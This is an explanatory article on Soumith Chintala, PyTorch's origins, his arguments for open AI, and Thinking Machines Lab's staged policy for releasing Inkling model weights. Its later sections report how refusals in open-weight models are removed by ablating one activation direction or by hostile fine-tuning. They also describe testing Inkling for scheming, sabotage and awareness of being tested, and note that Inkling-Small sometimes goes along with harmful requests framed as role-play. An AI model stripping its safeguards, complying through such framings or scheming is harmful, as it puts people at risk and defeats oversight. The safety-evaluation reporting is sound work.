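# Soumith Chintala's X account and its case for open-source AI

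## Who is Soumith Chintala, and what does the account post about?

Soumith Chintala is an AI researcher and engineer who co-created PyTorch, the free software library that most AI developers use to build and train neural networks. Since January 2026 he has been chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Mira Murati co-founded and runs. Before that he spent eleven years at Meta. He posts on X as @soumithchintala, most often about open-source AI. He was already contributing to free AI software two years before Meta hired him.

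### Torch and the benchmarks

Chintala grew up in Hyderabad and studied in Vellore. He took a master's degree at New York University, where he worked on pedestrian detection and character recognition in the lab of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2014, according to *Soumith Chintala*, a speaker profile from the AI Engineer conference series.

Of Chintala's early projects, Torch-7 mattered most to his later work. It was a neural network library that researchers used through Lua, a niche programming language. Ronan Collobert, Clement Farabet and Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote it around 2010. Chintala (2023) writes in *PyTorch's design origins* that he became deeply involved in 2012 and an official maintainer in April 2014. A maintainer decides which changes go into the code and, in a small project, also answers users' questions. Chintala writes on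 his website that he has answered thousands of questions across the Torch and PyTorch forums, and that Google DeepMind, Twitter and Facebook used Torch-7 at its peak.

In July 2014 he also started convnet-benchmarks, a public set of speed tests for convolutional networks, the kind of neural network then standard for recognising images. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code for almost any purpose. In *DeepMark* (2016), posted on GitHub under the username soumith, Chintala wrote that he had wanted "to increase competition among frameworks" so that the networks would run faster. The abstract of *cltorch*, Perkins's paper on competing software that runs Torch on chips from several makers, gives the software's rank on Chintala's page.

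He later came to dislike this sort of contest. In *Growing open-source from Torch to PyTorch*, a talk at a programming conference, Chintala (2021) said that the Torch developers had spent a lot of energy reacting to other people's comparisons when users needed other things. The PyTorch developers therefore made a point of never responding to speed benchmarks. If someone at a talk asked how fast PyTorch was, he would say that it was more flexible and probably within 10% of the alternatives' speed, and invite them to try it.

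### PyTorch

PyTorch began as an effort to fix Torch. Between late 2015 and mid-2016, a group of Torch contributors, including Chintala and Adam Paszke, separated the library's fast mathematical code from Lua so that other languages could use it. Paszke wrote to Chintala in early 2016 looking for an internship. The whole Torch team at FAIR was about three people, and Chintala asked him to come and build the next version. Sam Gross, who was between projects, joined full-time. They kept the old mathematical code and wrote a new design from scratch for Python, the language most researchers already used, borrowing ideas from a Japanese library called Chainer and a Torch add-on called torch-autograd. Chintala credits both but rejects the charge that PyTorch copied Chainer, saying that ideas passed between the two libraries until they looked alike. PyTorch launched publicly in January 2017, and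 Facebook AI (2020) names Chintala as a co-creator.

What the library does is easiest to see in a toy. A neural network is a chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. They start out random. Training consists of running an example through the network, measuring the error, and nudging every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller. PyTorch provides the layers, runs the arithmetic on graphics chips, and computes the direction of each nudge automatically. Here is one training example passing through a network of two layers:

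```python
import torch

first = torch.nn.Linear(3, 4)        # three numbers in, four out
second = torch.nn.Linear(4, 1)       # four numbers in, one out

x = torch.tensor([0.5, -1.0, 2.0])   # one example
hidden = torch.relu(first(x))        # negative values become zero
print(hidden)                        # read the four middle values

error = (second(hidden) - 1.0) ** 2  # distance from the right answer, 1
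error.backward()                     # trace the error back to the weights
print(first.weight.grad)             # how each weight affects the error
```

Each line runs when Python reaches it, so a researcher who suspects a problem in the middle of the network can stop there and print the values, as the code above does, or add an ordinary "if" or loop. With TensorFlow, Google's rival library, a programmer in those years first described the whole network and then handed the description to a separate engine. A print statement in the middle showed a placeholder because the values had not been computed yet.

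The difference mattered most to people whose data came in irregular shapes. A sentence may have four words or forty, and a Python loop runs once for each word. O'Reilly's *Why AI and machine learning researchers are beginning to embrace PyTorch*, an early interview with Chintala, pointed to researchers working with text and time series for this reason. The AI news site Synced (2019) wrote more broadly that TensorFlow, Caffe and Theano sacrificed ease of use and flexibility for speed. The first principle in PyTorch's official design guide is still usability over performance.

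The approach was also partly strategic. TensorFlow was rumoured to have ten to thirty times as many developers, and Google was aiming it at everybody, so Chintala and the others decided to serve only machine-learning researchers. They were betting that researchers would keep inventing stranger designs and that these would become mainstream. He concedes that if the field had settled for a decade on ResNets, a successful family of image networks from 2015, a narrower library built around them would have been the better product.

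The small team also paid close attention to users. For about two years, Chintala read nearly everything they wrote about PyTorch on Twitter, Reddit and the project's own forums. By the end, he was working fifteen hours a day and getting through about 500 GitHub notifications daily. A colleague, Edward Yang, then took over and built a process that could handle the volume.

PyTorch was free, but it needed paid engineers and had too few. Paszke and three undergraduate friends had written the first version of its software for training across many machines as a class project. Chintala therefore agreed to merge PyTorch with Caffe2, another Facebook library, which brought a larger team and steadier funding. Chintala (2022) writes in *Decisions and Pivots on PyTorch* that the merger came with a rule that only Facebook engineers could put the final version of a change into the code. He accepted the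 rule knowing that it would make work harder for outside contributors for a few years. The episode is relevant to debates about openness in AI because anyone could read, copy and alter PyTorch throughout, yet one company controlled what went into it. In September 2022, Meta moved the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software.

### Leaving Meta

Chintala led PyTorch for almost eight years by his own count, with a break from 2020 to 2022 to work on robotics. On 6 November 2025 he announced that he was leaving PyTorch and Meta. He gives two kinds of reasons in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (Chintala, 2025).

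One was personal. He did not want to spend decades on a single thing, as Guido van Rossum has with Python and Linus Torvalds with Linux. He wanted to do something small again, and thought he would regret never having tried anything outside Meta. He could have moved to another job at the company but chose not to.

The other was that he thought PyTorch could now manage without him. He had begun planning his exit with his manager a year earlier, around the birth of his daughter, and by August 2025 the team was solving its hard problems without relying on him. In the same post he put PyTorch's adoption in AI at more than 90%, without giving a source. He thanked Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Schroepfer, Meta's former technology chief, for believing that giving software away was sound business as well as important in itself. The post contains no complaint about Meta's commitment to open source, but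 one would not expect a grievance in a farewell post, so its absence is weak evidence about how he saw the company's direction.

Within two weeks he had joined Thinking Machines Lab, as LatestLY reported on 19 November. He started as a member of technical staff. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced on X that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, one of its co-founders, and that Chintala would be the new chief technology officer; New India Abroad reproduced the post. (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) is dated 15 January because it uses UTC.) Zoph and two other members of the founding team were going back to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that week, in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, that the company had raised about $2 billion and had one product on the market. The product was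 Tinker, a paid service for fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further to suit it to a task.

Chintala still appears to hold the post. AI Engineer lists it as his current job in an undated profile written after the January appointment.

### Three things people call open

PyTorch is open-source software, which means anyone may read, use, change and share its source code. A competent programmer can use that code to rebuild the program, find the causes of bugs and fix them.

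A trained AI model does not fit this definition neatly, because no one wrote its most important part, the weights. The toy network above has 21 of them, counting the constants that each layer adds. The code specifies how to combine the weights, but their values come from training and depend on the data. A developer can therefore release the code, the weights or the data, in any combination.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. People can use the model on their own machines, study its behaviour and fine-tune it, but the weights alone don't let them rebuild it or check what its makers trained it on. Open-source AI in the strict sense requires the code, the weights and enough information about the training data, all free to use, study and change.

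Inkling, a model from Chintala's own company, is open-weight but not open-source AI in the strict sense. Thinking Machines Lab announced it in *Inkling* (2026) and made all 975 billion weights available under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. But the programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying document on training data (Willison, 2026).

People use "open-source AI" for both, which obscures a disagreement about how much a developer has to give away. Someone who praises open-source AI on X could mean either.

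### The feed

The bio on Chintala's account reads "AI is delicious when it is accessible and open-source". He used similar words in his farewell to Meta, where he asked the people he was leaving behind to "keep making AI delicious and accessible".

The best available count of what he posts about comes from the link-sharing site Digg, which automatically classified 200 of the account's recent posts in mid-2026. Open-source AI was the largest topic, at 30.9%.

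The 30.9% figure is less precise than its decimal point suggests. Software sorted the posts, and a post about a new PyTorch release, for example, could reasonably go under open source or programming tools. The figure also can't be a simple count, since 30.9% of 200 is 61.8 posts. Digg may have split some posts between topics or left some out. Even a random sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and these were the latest posts, not a random sample. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026, and if the sample included those weeks, open models would make up more of it than usual.

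Still, the ranking fits what Chintala does away from X. The talks and interviews listed on his website were for years nearly all about Torch, PyTorch and image generation, a field in which he co-wrote several well-known papers. In 2024, openness itself became a prominent topic, with a March podcast called "Open Source AI is AI we can Trust" and a July keynote called "Unapologetically Open Science" at one of the main machine-learning conferences.

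Chintala's longer posts are more candid than a company account's would be. In a thread of 19 January 2022, for PyTorch's fifth birthday, he moved fairly quickly from congratulations to decisions that had gone badly or had drawbacks. He called TorchScript, an attempt to make PyTorch programs easier to optimise and deploy, "a rough ride". He said researchers who joked that little had changed in years were partly right, and apologised for some badly designed features. He also listed a Twitter account "that we set on fire" among the things that got PyTorch going in its first year, so posting helped the project find users from the start.

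That thread is easy to read today because Chintala reprinted it on his blog. Most of his posts have no such copy, and old posts on X are hard to retrieve, so any account of what he has written there is partial. The posts that can be found tend to be ones he thought worth keeping or a journalist thought worth quoting, so they include more announcements and long reflections than quick replies and arguments. Failing to find a post on some question is weak evidence that he never wrote one.

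## Why does Chintala think AI should be open, and do the arguments hold?

Chintala's main argument for open AI is that people with little money should be able to get capable models and build on them without asking a company first. He also argues that wide access brings in feedback from more kinds of people, that closed AI concentrates power, that closed research produces worse science, and that companies like Meta benefit from giving AI away. The access argument is the strongest, at least for small models. The feedback argument depends on infrastructure that did not exist when he made it, and the argument about companies holds only as long as their business stays the same.

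Chintala made his fullest case for open AI in interviews while he worked for Meta. In a 2023 post, he wrote that one company's closed effort "rate limits" people's imaginations and needs. (A rate limit caps how many requests each user can send to a service.) In the March 2024 Latent Space podcast episode *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust*, the hosts read him the line, and he spent about thirteen minutes explaining it.

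Chintala began by saying of model weights that "no one even knows what source means for these things", so the hosts could take "open source" to mean "open". His praise therefore covers open-weight models, including those with commercial restrictions.

### A student in India with no money

Chintala had no internet for part of his childhood and only a slow mobile connection in college. As knowledge moved online, he learned faster and for free, and he thinks this is a large part of why he ended up where he did.

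The general argument for openness is that many people could do something useful with AI but can't pay for it. More people will build with a model they can download and use for free, without anyone's permission, than with a closed one that costs money at some scale, and some will build things its maker would never have tried. Chintala repeatedly uses the example of an imaginary student in India who neither understands nor cares about the licence. In *Highlights from #GenNYC* (2024), the venture capital firm Lightspeed's account of a June event, he makes the same point about businesses, which can build on an open model "without having to go through a bunch of agreements".

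Anyone can download open weights for free, but they still have to pay for a computer that can run them. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes. The smallest version of Llama 2, the model family Meta released in July 2023, has 7 billion weights and takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The largest has 70 billion weights and needs 140 gigabytes, or several data-centre chips. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, needs nearly two terabytes. Compression can cut these sizes to about a quarter, with some loss of quality. Even so, a student who owns only a phone gets more from a free closed chatbot than from the weights of a 70-billion-weight model.

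Training such a model is even harder to afford. Meta used about 3.3 million chip-hours to train the three sizes of Llama 2, by Latent Space's count. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $6.6 million, not counting salaries, data and failed runs. Lightspeed estimated that by mid-2024 each model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The best reply is that most people don't need to train a model from scratch, because they can adapt an existing one with far less computing power. A common method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA trains two smaller grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together they have 65,536 weights, one for every 256 in the layer. Chintala's student could do this to a small model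 on a borrowed gaming computer. A closed provider may also offer fine-tuning, but it sets the price and decides which changes to allow.

So the argument works for people with some hardware or a small budget, and less well for the student he has in mind.

His posts from the following year show the same preference in everyday use. On 18 December 2024, Chintala asked on Bluesky, a rival to X where he uses the same handle, for an open-source or self-hosted tool to combine his email, calendar and messages. Two days later he complained there that context was "still siloed for stupid reasons". On 17 March 2025 he promoted torchcodec, a video-decoding library that the PyTorch developers had released a few months earlier, and noted that the AI company Hugging Face had already built it into its robotics software.

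These posts are about tools. His Bluesky feed from those months has no posts about DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model that dominated AI news in January 2025, though he may have discussed it on X.

### Whose feedback shapes a model

Chintala told Latent Space that if you want AI aligned with humans, "you want all humans to give feedback", and that they need access to the technology first. He lives in New York, and when he visits Silicon Valley he finds friends discussing Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would capture a star's energy, which most of the world doesn't know or care about. He said that people who make decisions inside a bubble probably make bad ones for everyone else. At the Lightspeed event he added that a Californian provider may have biases that don't suit much of the world, and that open models can be adapted to local markets faster.

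Feedback matters here because developers use it to finish training a model. People judge the model's answers, for example by choosing the better of two replies, and developers train it further towards the preferred ones. If the judges are all alike, the model will reflect their tastes.

But Chintala said in the same interview that access alone does not produce feedback. He guessed, without offering data, that people used all open models together about as much as OpenAI's GPT, and that less than 1% of open-model use resulted in any feedback to developers. Most popular apps for running open models had no feedback button. Hobbyists on Reddit produced many variants, but trained them on the same few preference datasets, which he called too narrow.

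To fix this, he proposed a central "sinkhole", a service perhaps funded by Hugging Face, to which any app could send text rated good or bad. Volunteers would add the button to each app, and researchers would filter out the spam. He expected advertisers to try to slip their products into the training data.

Shawn Wang (swyx), one of the hosts, brought up Open Assistant, a volunteer project that had collected feedback on its own website. Its critics thought people who visit a site to rate a chatbot don't represent ordinary users. Chintala agreed that one or two sites would never be enough and suggested starting with the hundred most popular apps.

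That still leaves two difficulties. Many people run a model on their own machine to keep what they type private, and a central log would end that privacy. A closed chatbot with users in every country may also already gather more varied feedback than the open models do. But its users have no say in how the company uses that feedback. Open weights give them a say, since a group that dislikes the company's choices can retrain the model. The result is many models, each fitted to a different group, rather than one model aligned with everyone. Chintala seems comfortable with that. He said that people were using open models in ways Silicon Valley wouldn't allow, some good and some bad.

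### Trust

On the podcast, Chintala argued that closed source means "centralization of power", which is "really hard to trust", and that open models were breaking up the dominance of two or three providers. The podcast's title instead suggests the familiar argument that people can trust what they can inspect and change.

He also had a theory that people disagree because of how they grew up. Those who grew up in a society they trusted tend to think closed models are safer, while those who grew up assuming the government was corrupt tend to prefer open ones. He put himself in the second group and admitted that the idea might be "a little controversial". It may well explain many people's opinions, but it doesn't show which opinion is right. Someone from a country with a corrupt police force could just as reasonably worry about what the police would do with a powerful, freely available model.

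The argument about power is stronger without the psychology. Once people have a copy of the weights, the company that made them can't raise the price, change how that copy behaves or cut off access to it. The company still decides what the next model will be and whether to release it. Mark Zuckerberg used similar reasoning in a July 2024 article, excerpted in LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, though he was running one of them at the time.

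Being able to inspect a model is a weaker reason to trust it, at least when a company publishes only the weights. Nobody can read several billion numbers and learn why a model gave a certain answer. *Case-in-Point* is a discussion on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open source. One member there wrote that for Llama to qualify, Meta would still have to publish, among other things, the training code, the code that prepared the data, and the sources of the data. The opening post of *DeepSeek-R1*, another thread on the forum, praises the many tools that DeepSeek released but also says the model is not Open Source AI.

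A model's weights are still useful to anyone who wants to study it. With them, a researcher can measure what happens inside the model as it runs, repeat the same test many times, and know that nobody has replaced the model between runs.

People can check claims about ordinary software by reading its code. On 20 December 2024, Chintala posted that he had dug into the code of Genesis, a viral physics simulator for robotics, because its website was "hypey and unclear" and he didn't want to "just blindly retweet". Downloading Llama doesn't give people a comparable way to check what Meta says about the model's training data.

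### Closed science

Chintala says AI grew more open from about 2010 to 2017, as researchers pressed one another to publish code so that others would adopt their methods. Large language models reversed this. OpenAI stopped releasing its work, and DeepMind more or less did too. He thinks scientists who work in isolation end up believing "their own bullshit". In the abstract of his July 2024 keynote, *Unapologetically Open Science* (Chintala, 2024), he called the trend away from openness "alarming for scientific progress" and blamed a mixture of energy, capital, geopolitics and disputes over intellectual property.

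Chintala argues that science advances when outsiders can check a result and build on it, and that closed labs prevent both, so the field advances more slowly or goes astray. On the podcast, he gave LoRA and DPO as examples of what openness had produced. DPO is a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences. If closed labs had already invented these methods in private, he said, that "does not advance humanity in any way".

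DPO is a fair example because Stanford academics published it in 2023 and tested it on models with public weights. LoRA is a poor example because Microsoft researchers published it in 2021 and tested it on GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released. Open models helped make LoRA popular, but the need to fine-tune them doesn't explain where it came from. Both cases do support publishing methods, which a company can do while keeping its weights private.

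Chintala's better example is OPT, a language model that Meta released in May 2022 along with its training logbook. He recalled that everyone had said training such models was complicated, but nobody had explained why in any detail. He conceded that the model was probably undertrained, but other developers could learn from the log.

Some later releases have disclosed less. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Latent Space's news digest relayed readers' complaint that the technical report left out how much text the model had trained on, though the digest also described the release as a fairly complete recipe for other parts of the training. The student in India needs only the weights, but a scientist trying to reproduce a result also needs the data and the method, so open science requires more disclosure than access does.

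### What a company gets for giving AI away

Lightspeed reports Chintala's philosophy on AI at Meta as "If it helps the world, it probably helps us." He told Latent Space how the argument had gone when Facebook started its research lab and people asked why it would want an open one:

1. Meta makes its money from products such as Facebook and Instagram, and does not sell AI.
2. The state of AI was holding those products back, in content moderation for example.
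3. Open research speeds up AI, and Meta can use the advances whoever makes them.

So Meta gains by publishing, even if others do too. Chintala said the reasoning for Llama was much the same but "a bit more nuanced". At the Lightspeed event, he said the decision to release Llama came naturally.

Fortune (2023) reported that Llama 2's terms required any company with 700 million or more monthly users to ask Meta for a licence, and that Snapchat had 750 million. This fits the commercial argument well enough, because a company that wants AI in general to improve may still not want to help its closest rivals.

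The argument is weakest in its first premise. A company that starts selling AI has less reason to publish it, because every free copy is a possible lost sale. Chintala's history of the field shows labs becoming less open as their models became more valuable, and his keynote abstract lists capital pressure among the causes. He was describing Meta's interests in 2024 and made no promise on the company's behalf. He no longer works there.

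People keep the models a company has already released, but models age quickly. Chintala compared the Llama series to successive iPhones, with the team always deciding when to stop work on one and begin the next. If a company stops releasing models, its users get no newer versions.

A better answer is that other companies may have other reasons to share. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights, which would let other firms run the model on their own machines. Giving a model away can help a company short of chips reach customers it could not otherwise serve. The supply of open models then depends on several firms' interests, which need not all change at once.

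### Is PyTorch a fair precedent?

Defenders of open weights can point to PyTorch, which Meta paid for and gave away, and which became the standard. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023), published ten days after the model's release, cites the company's experience with PyTorch and shared hardware designs as grounds for opening Llama. Meta had received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

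PyTorch shows that free distribution can spread a technology widely and that a company can benefit from this. Chintala told Latent Space that having its library as the standard gave Meta "a timeline edge" and leverage in its own work.

It is less clear that model weights bring the same reward. Programmers write their code around PyTorch, which makes it a nuisance to leave. Chintala said that open models are easier to switch between, so people simply use a better one when it appears. He considered this an advantage because the best model wins, but it also means that Meta could pay for a popular model and lose its users to a competitor the following month.

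Software and models also improve in different ways. When people wanted PyTorch to run on the graphics chips in Apple's laptops, Chintala's team got Apple to assign engineers to the work, and everyone received the result in the next version. Users' changes to a model rarely make it back into the shared version. The hobbyists on Reddit each had their own variant of Llama, and there was no routine way to combine thousands of variants into one better Llama.

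Cost is another issue. In July 2026, days after Kimi K3 appeared, Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The same month, Yann LeCun, who once ran the lab where Chintala studied, answered a charge of "dumping", which in trade means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. LeCun listed PyTorch among the software that people have long given away without objection. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, replied that frontier models cost far more to make. Chintala did not take part in the exchange.

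LeCun's list shows that giving something away is not suspicious in itself. Copying a file costs almost nothing, whether it contains a library or a model. But Manheim is right about the expense, which matters most if the company giving the project away loses interest. Two years earlier, Chintala had said on Latent Space that volunteers can build something like the Linux kernel in their spare time, but could not do what a large company does when it spends heavily on a project and then gives the result away. PyTorch began with a team of about three. If Meta had abandoned it in 2022, other companies could have continued developing the code from where Meta stopped. If Meta abandoned Llama, others could keep adapting it, but they would have to pay for the next big training run themselves.

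## What has Chintala said about releasing powerful models and regulating them?

Chintala's clearest statement on releasing powerful models is that outsiders must finish safety testing before a model's weights are released. He posted this on X on 5 November 2026, when Thinking Machines Lab launched a model but held back the weights. The company has explained its reasoning about dangerous models more fully than he has, and no post by him about a particular law has been found.

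### The Inkling releases

Between July and November 2026, the company released four models in its Inkling family and published the weights of each, sometimes after a delay.

| Model | Weights in total | Active at a time | First shown | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 15 July | 15 July |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 15 July, as a preview | 30 July |
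| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 5 November, on Tinker only | about a week later |
| Inkling 2 Mini | about 26 billion | 3 billion | by 20 November | by 20 November |

The two size columns differ because all four are mixture-of-experts models. Most of the weights in such a model belong to separate blocks, called experts, and the model saves a great deal of computation by using only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). Inkling-Small uses 6 of 256 experts, plus 2 that are always on, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

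Thinking Machines Lab called the first Inkling "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommended it as a base for fine-tuning. Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher than Inkling-Small on a general index of ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), and was set to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released.

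Thinking Machines at first kept the weights of Inkling 2 Small closed. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company said it intended to publish them the following week, after outside testers had finished. In the meantime, customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker but couldn't download the result.

Chintala's post that day made the same promise, that the weights would follow once outside safety testing was complete, and added, "cant skimp on that". He also wrote of continuing to "decentralize and democratize intelligence". In 2024 he had acknowledged that people put open models to bad uses as well as good ones, and the November post added a condition that the developer has to meet before releasing the weights.

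The statement is weak evidence of his views. He wrote it as an executive promoting a product on launch day, and it doesn't say what he would do if the testers found something serious. The company had also set a tentative release date before testing was over, so it presumably expected no bad news. Still, he publicly accepted a delay for safety on a model he plainly wanted people to have.

### The company's release policy

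Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the delay. It was published on 31 July, the day after Inkling-Small's weights were released. It is credited to the company and not to any individual, so it is better evidence of the company's view than of Chintala's.

The policy starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release. Once a model is released, the company can no longer block a user, add a filter or switch the model off, and anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Thinking Machines cites research in which refusals were eliminated just by removing a single direction from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

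People routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Casper, an MIT researcher who works on AI safeguards, said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that 7,000 such models have had their safeguards deliberately removed, and warned that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

The company's main example of what could go wrong is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. A model like that could help defenders patch their systems sooner, but it could also help attackers break into the many systems that nobody had patched yet. Thinking Machines doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger. It concludes that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

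It therefore asks two questions before a release. Is the model safe, including after someone has stripped out its guardrails? And are defenders ready for it? The second question creates an awkward problem, because defenders prepare by working with capable models, and every extra person with access is also a person who might misuse it. The company's answer is staged release, in which it widens access as evidence comes in. It describes several kinds of access short of publication:

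- Trusted organisations use the model early, on the company's computers, to find and patch weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it there, for example to detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its inner workings.
- The public uses a monitored version, which lets the company see how people try to misuse it.

These steps don't have to end in publication. The company says it will choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and a model it holds back today might become safe to release later, when defences have improved.

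The company admits that it hasn't settled how much evidence is enough, how to measure whether defenders are ready, or which warning signs should stop a release. It planned to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether a given release followed the policy.

The company expressly applied this staged approach to Inkling 2 Small. About a week on Tinker gave the testers time to finish, but it was hardly long enough for hospitals or software firms to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

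Thinking Machines is also interested in leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals, but it can less easily teach the model knowledge that was left out. Early experiments have gone well, but a capable model might work out what the filter removed, and it can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt. The company calls the method an open research question and warns that dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too hard to separate cleanly.

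### How the company tested Inkling

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and Inkling-Small in three ways. Its own staff ran tests on weapons-related science and hacking, on direct requests for harmful content, and on harmful prompts paired with innocent look-alikes in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. It then fine-tuned the models to bring out the worst they could do. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling:

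- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was under test.

Thinking Machines concluded from this that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. In the company's internal tests, Inkling and Inkling-Small performed in line with other open models. The main weakness it reports for Inkling-Small is that the model sometimes goes along with harmful requests framed as role-play or made indirectly. The company advises developers to put separate filters around the model.

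The published scores fit that description. On the adversarial half of FORTRESS, a safety test where higher is better, Inkling scored 78.0% and Inkling-Small 71.6%. The other open models in the company's comparison ranged from 32.0% to 86.3%. Those scores are for the models as shipped, but an attacker with the weights would modify them, so tests on versions with their refusals suppressed are more relevant to an open release. The company used such versions to estimate what Inkling-Small could do in weapons and hacking, and found no material increase over models people could already download.

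Outside testing is better than none, but Thinking Machines chose the testers, chose what counted as "material", and drew the overall conclusion itself.

### A baseline that rises

The company based that conclusion on whether Inkling would add much to the danger from models that anyone could already download. But each release adds another such model, so the next developer compares its own model with a slightly more dangerous set.

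If developers could measure danger and treated an increase of up to 5% as immaterial, ten successive releases could each pass, even from different companies, and the tenth could be 63% more dangerous than the original model (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A less careful competitor could also raise the baseline for everyone by publishing a much more dangerous model.

A decent reply to this is that if an equally dangerous model is already on the internet, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and deprives people of its benefits. Added risk is the right thing for a company to measure when it decides whether to release a model. The problem comes from the combined effect of many such decisions, and one company's release policy can't do much about that.

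Thinking Machines seems aware of part of the problem. It writes that showing a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", and it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. This comparison is broader, but it is still with what is already available. The question about defenders could provide a fixed limit, because a model might be too dangerous for the world's current defences however many similar models exist, but someone would first have to measure those defences.

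The measurements are immature even for a single model. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026), Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits and listed estimating added risk and worst-case risk among the problems it wanted them to work on. It had relied on its own estimates of both when it released Inkling a month earlier.

### Who can run 594 billion weights?

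Caution about releasing a model's weights matters less to someone who couldn't have used them anyway. Inkling 2 Small's 594 billion weights take up 297 gigabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds about a ninth of that.

Activating only 17 billion weights at a time reduces the arithmetic a mixture of experts requires, but not the storage. Those weights come to 8.5 gigabytes, but the next token may require different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them within easy reach.

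A running model also needs memory for the conversation and for intermediate results. Inkling-Small's weights take up 138 gigabytes at four bits, but Thinking Machines specifies at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, or one Nvidia B300 chip or two older H200s. At the same ratio, Inkling 2 Small would need nearly 390 gigabytes, or two B300s. A university department or a medium-sized company can buy or rent those, while the student in India from Chintala's 2024 interview would have to rent them by the hour.

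With hosted fine-tuning, the company keeps the model on its own chips, and the customer sends in examples and pays by the amount of text. *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), a listing in the software directory TrustList, gives Tinker's training price as $1.50 per million tokens for shorter texts. If the student had 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each and trained on them three times, the total would be three million tokens and cost $4.50. Using the finished model costs extra.

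Thinking Machines says this kind of service "captures most of the benefits of openness" while the provider can still watch for misuse and cut people off. That is fair if the benefit is being able to adapt a good model cheaply. But a provider that can cut people off has the centralised power that Chintala distrusted in 2024, and customers who can't download the adapted model can't take it elsewhere. Hosted access is therefore a good substitute for open weights on cost, but not on independence. Thinking Machines also earns money from Tinker, which gives it a reason to rate hosted access highly.

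Small models avoid most of this. Inkling 2 Mini has about 26 billion weights, which would take up 13 gigabytes at four bits each, although Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) notes that the company stores some of them less compactly. The model runs some of its layers three times in a loop, which makes it behave like a larger model without using more memory. A good gaming computer can hold it, with no provider involved.

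### Laws and the July letters

Chintala has no known posts about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, California's SB 1047 (a bill on the safety of large models that the governor vetoed in 2024) or the 2026 proposals to restrict open weights. His other remarks don't settle what he thinks of them, since someone can love open models and want the government to require tests, or think everyone should test thoroughly but oppose a law about it.

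His company had a stake in the debate that began in July 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter against restrictions, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google, which joined late.

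The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, keep the market competitive and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally good models, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a closed company misses. They ask politicians to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for shared computing and data.

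They also defend distillation, training one model on another's output. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter. Thinking Machines has used a form of distillation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

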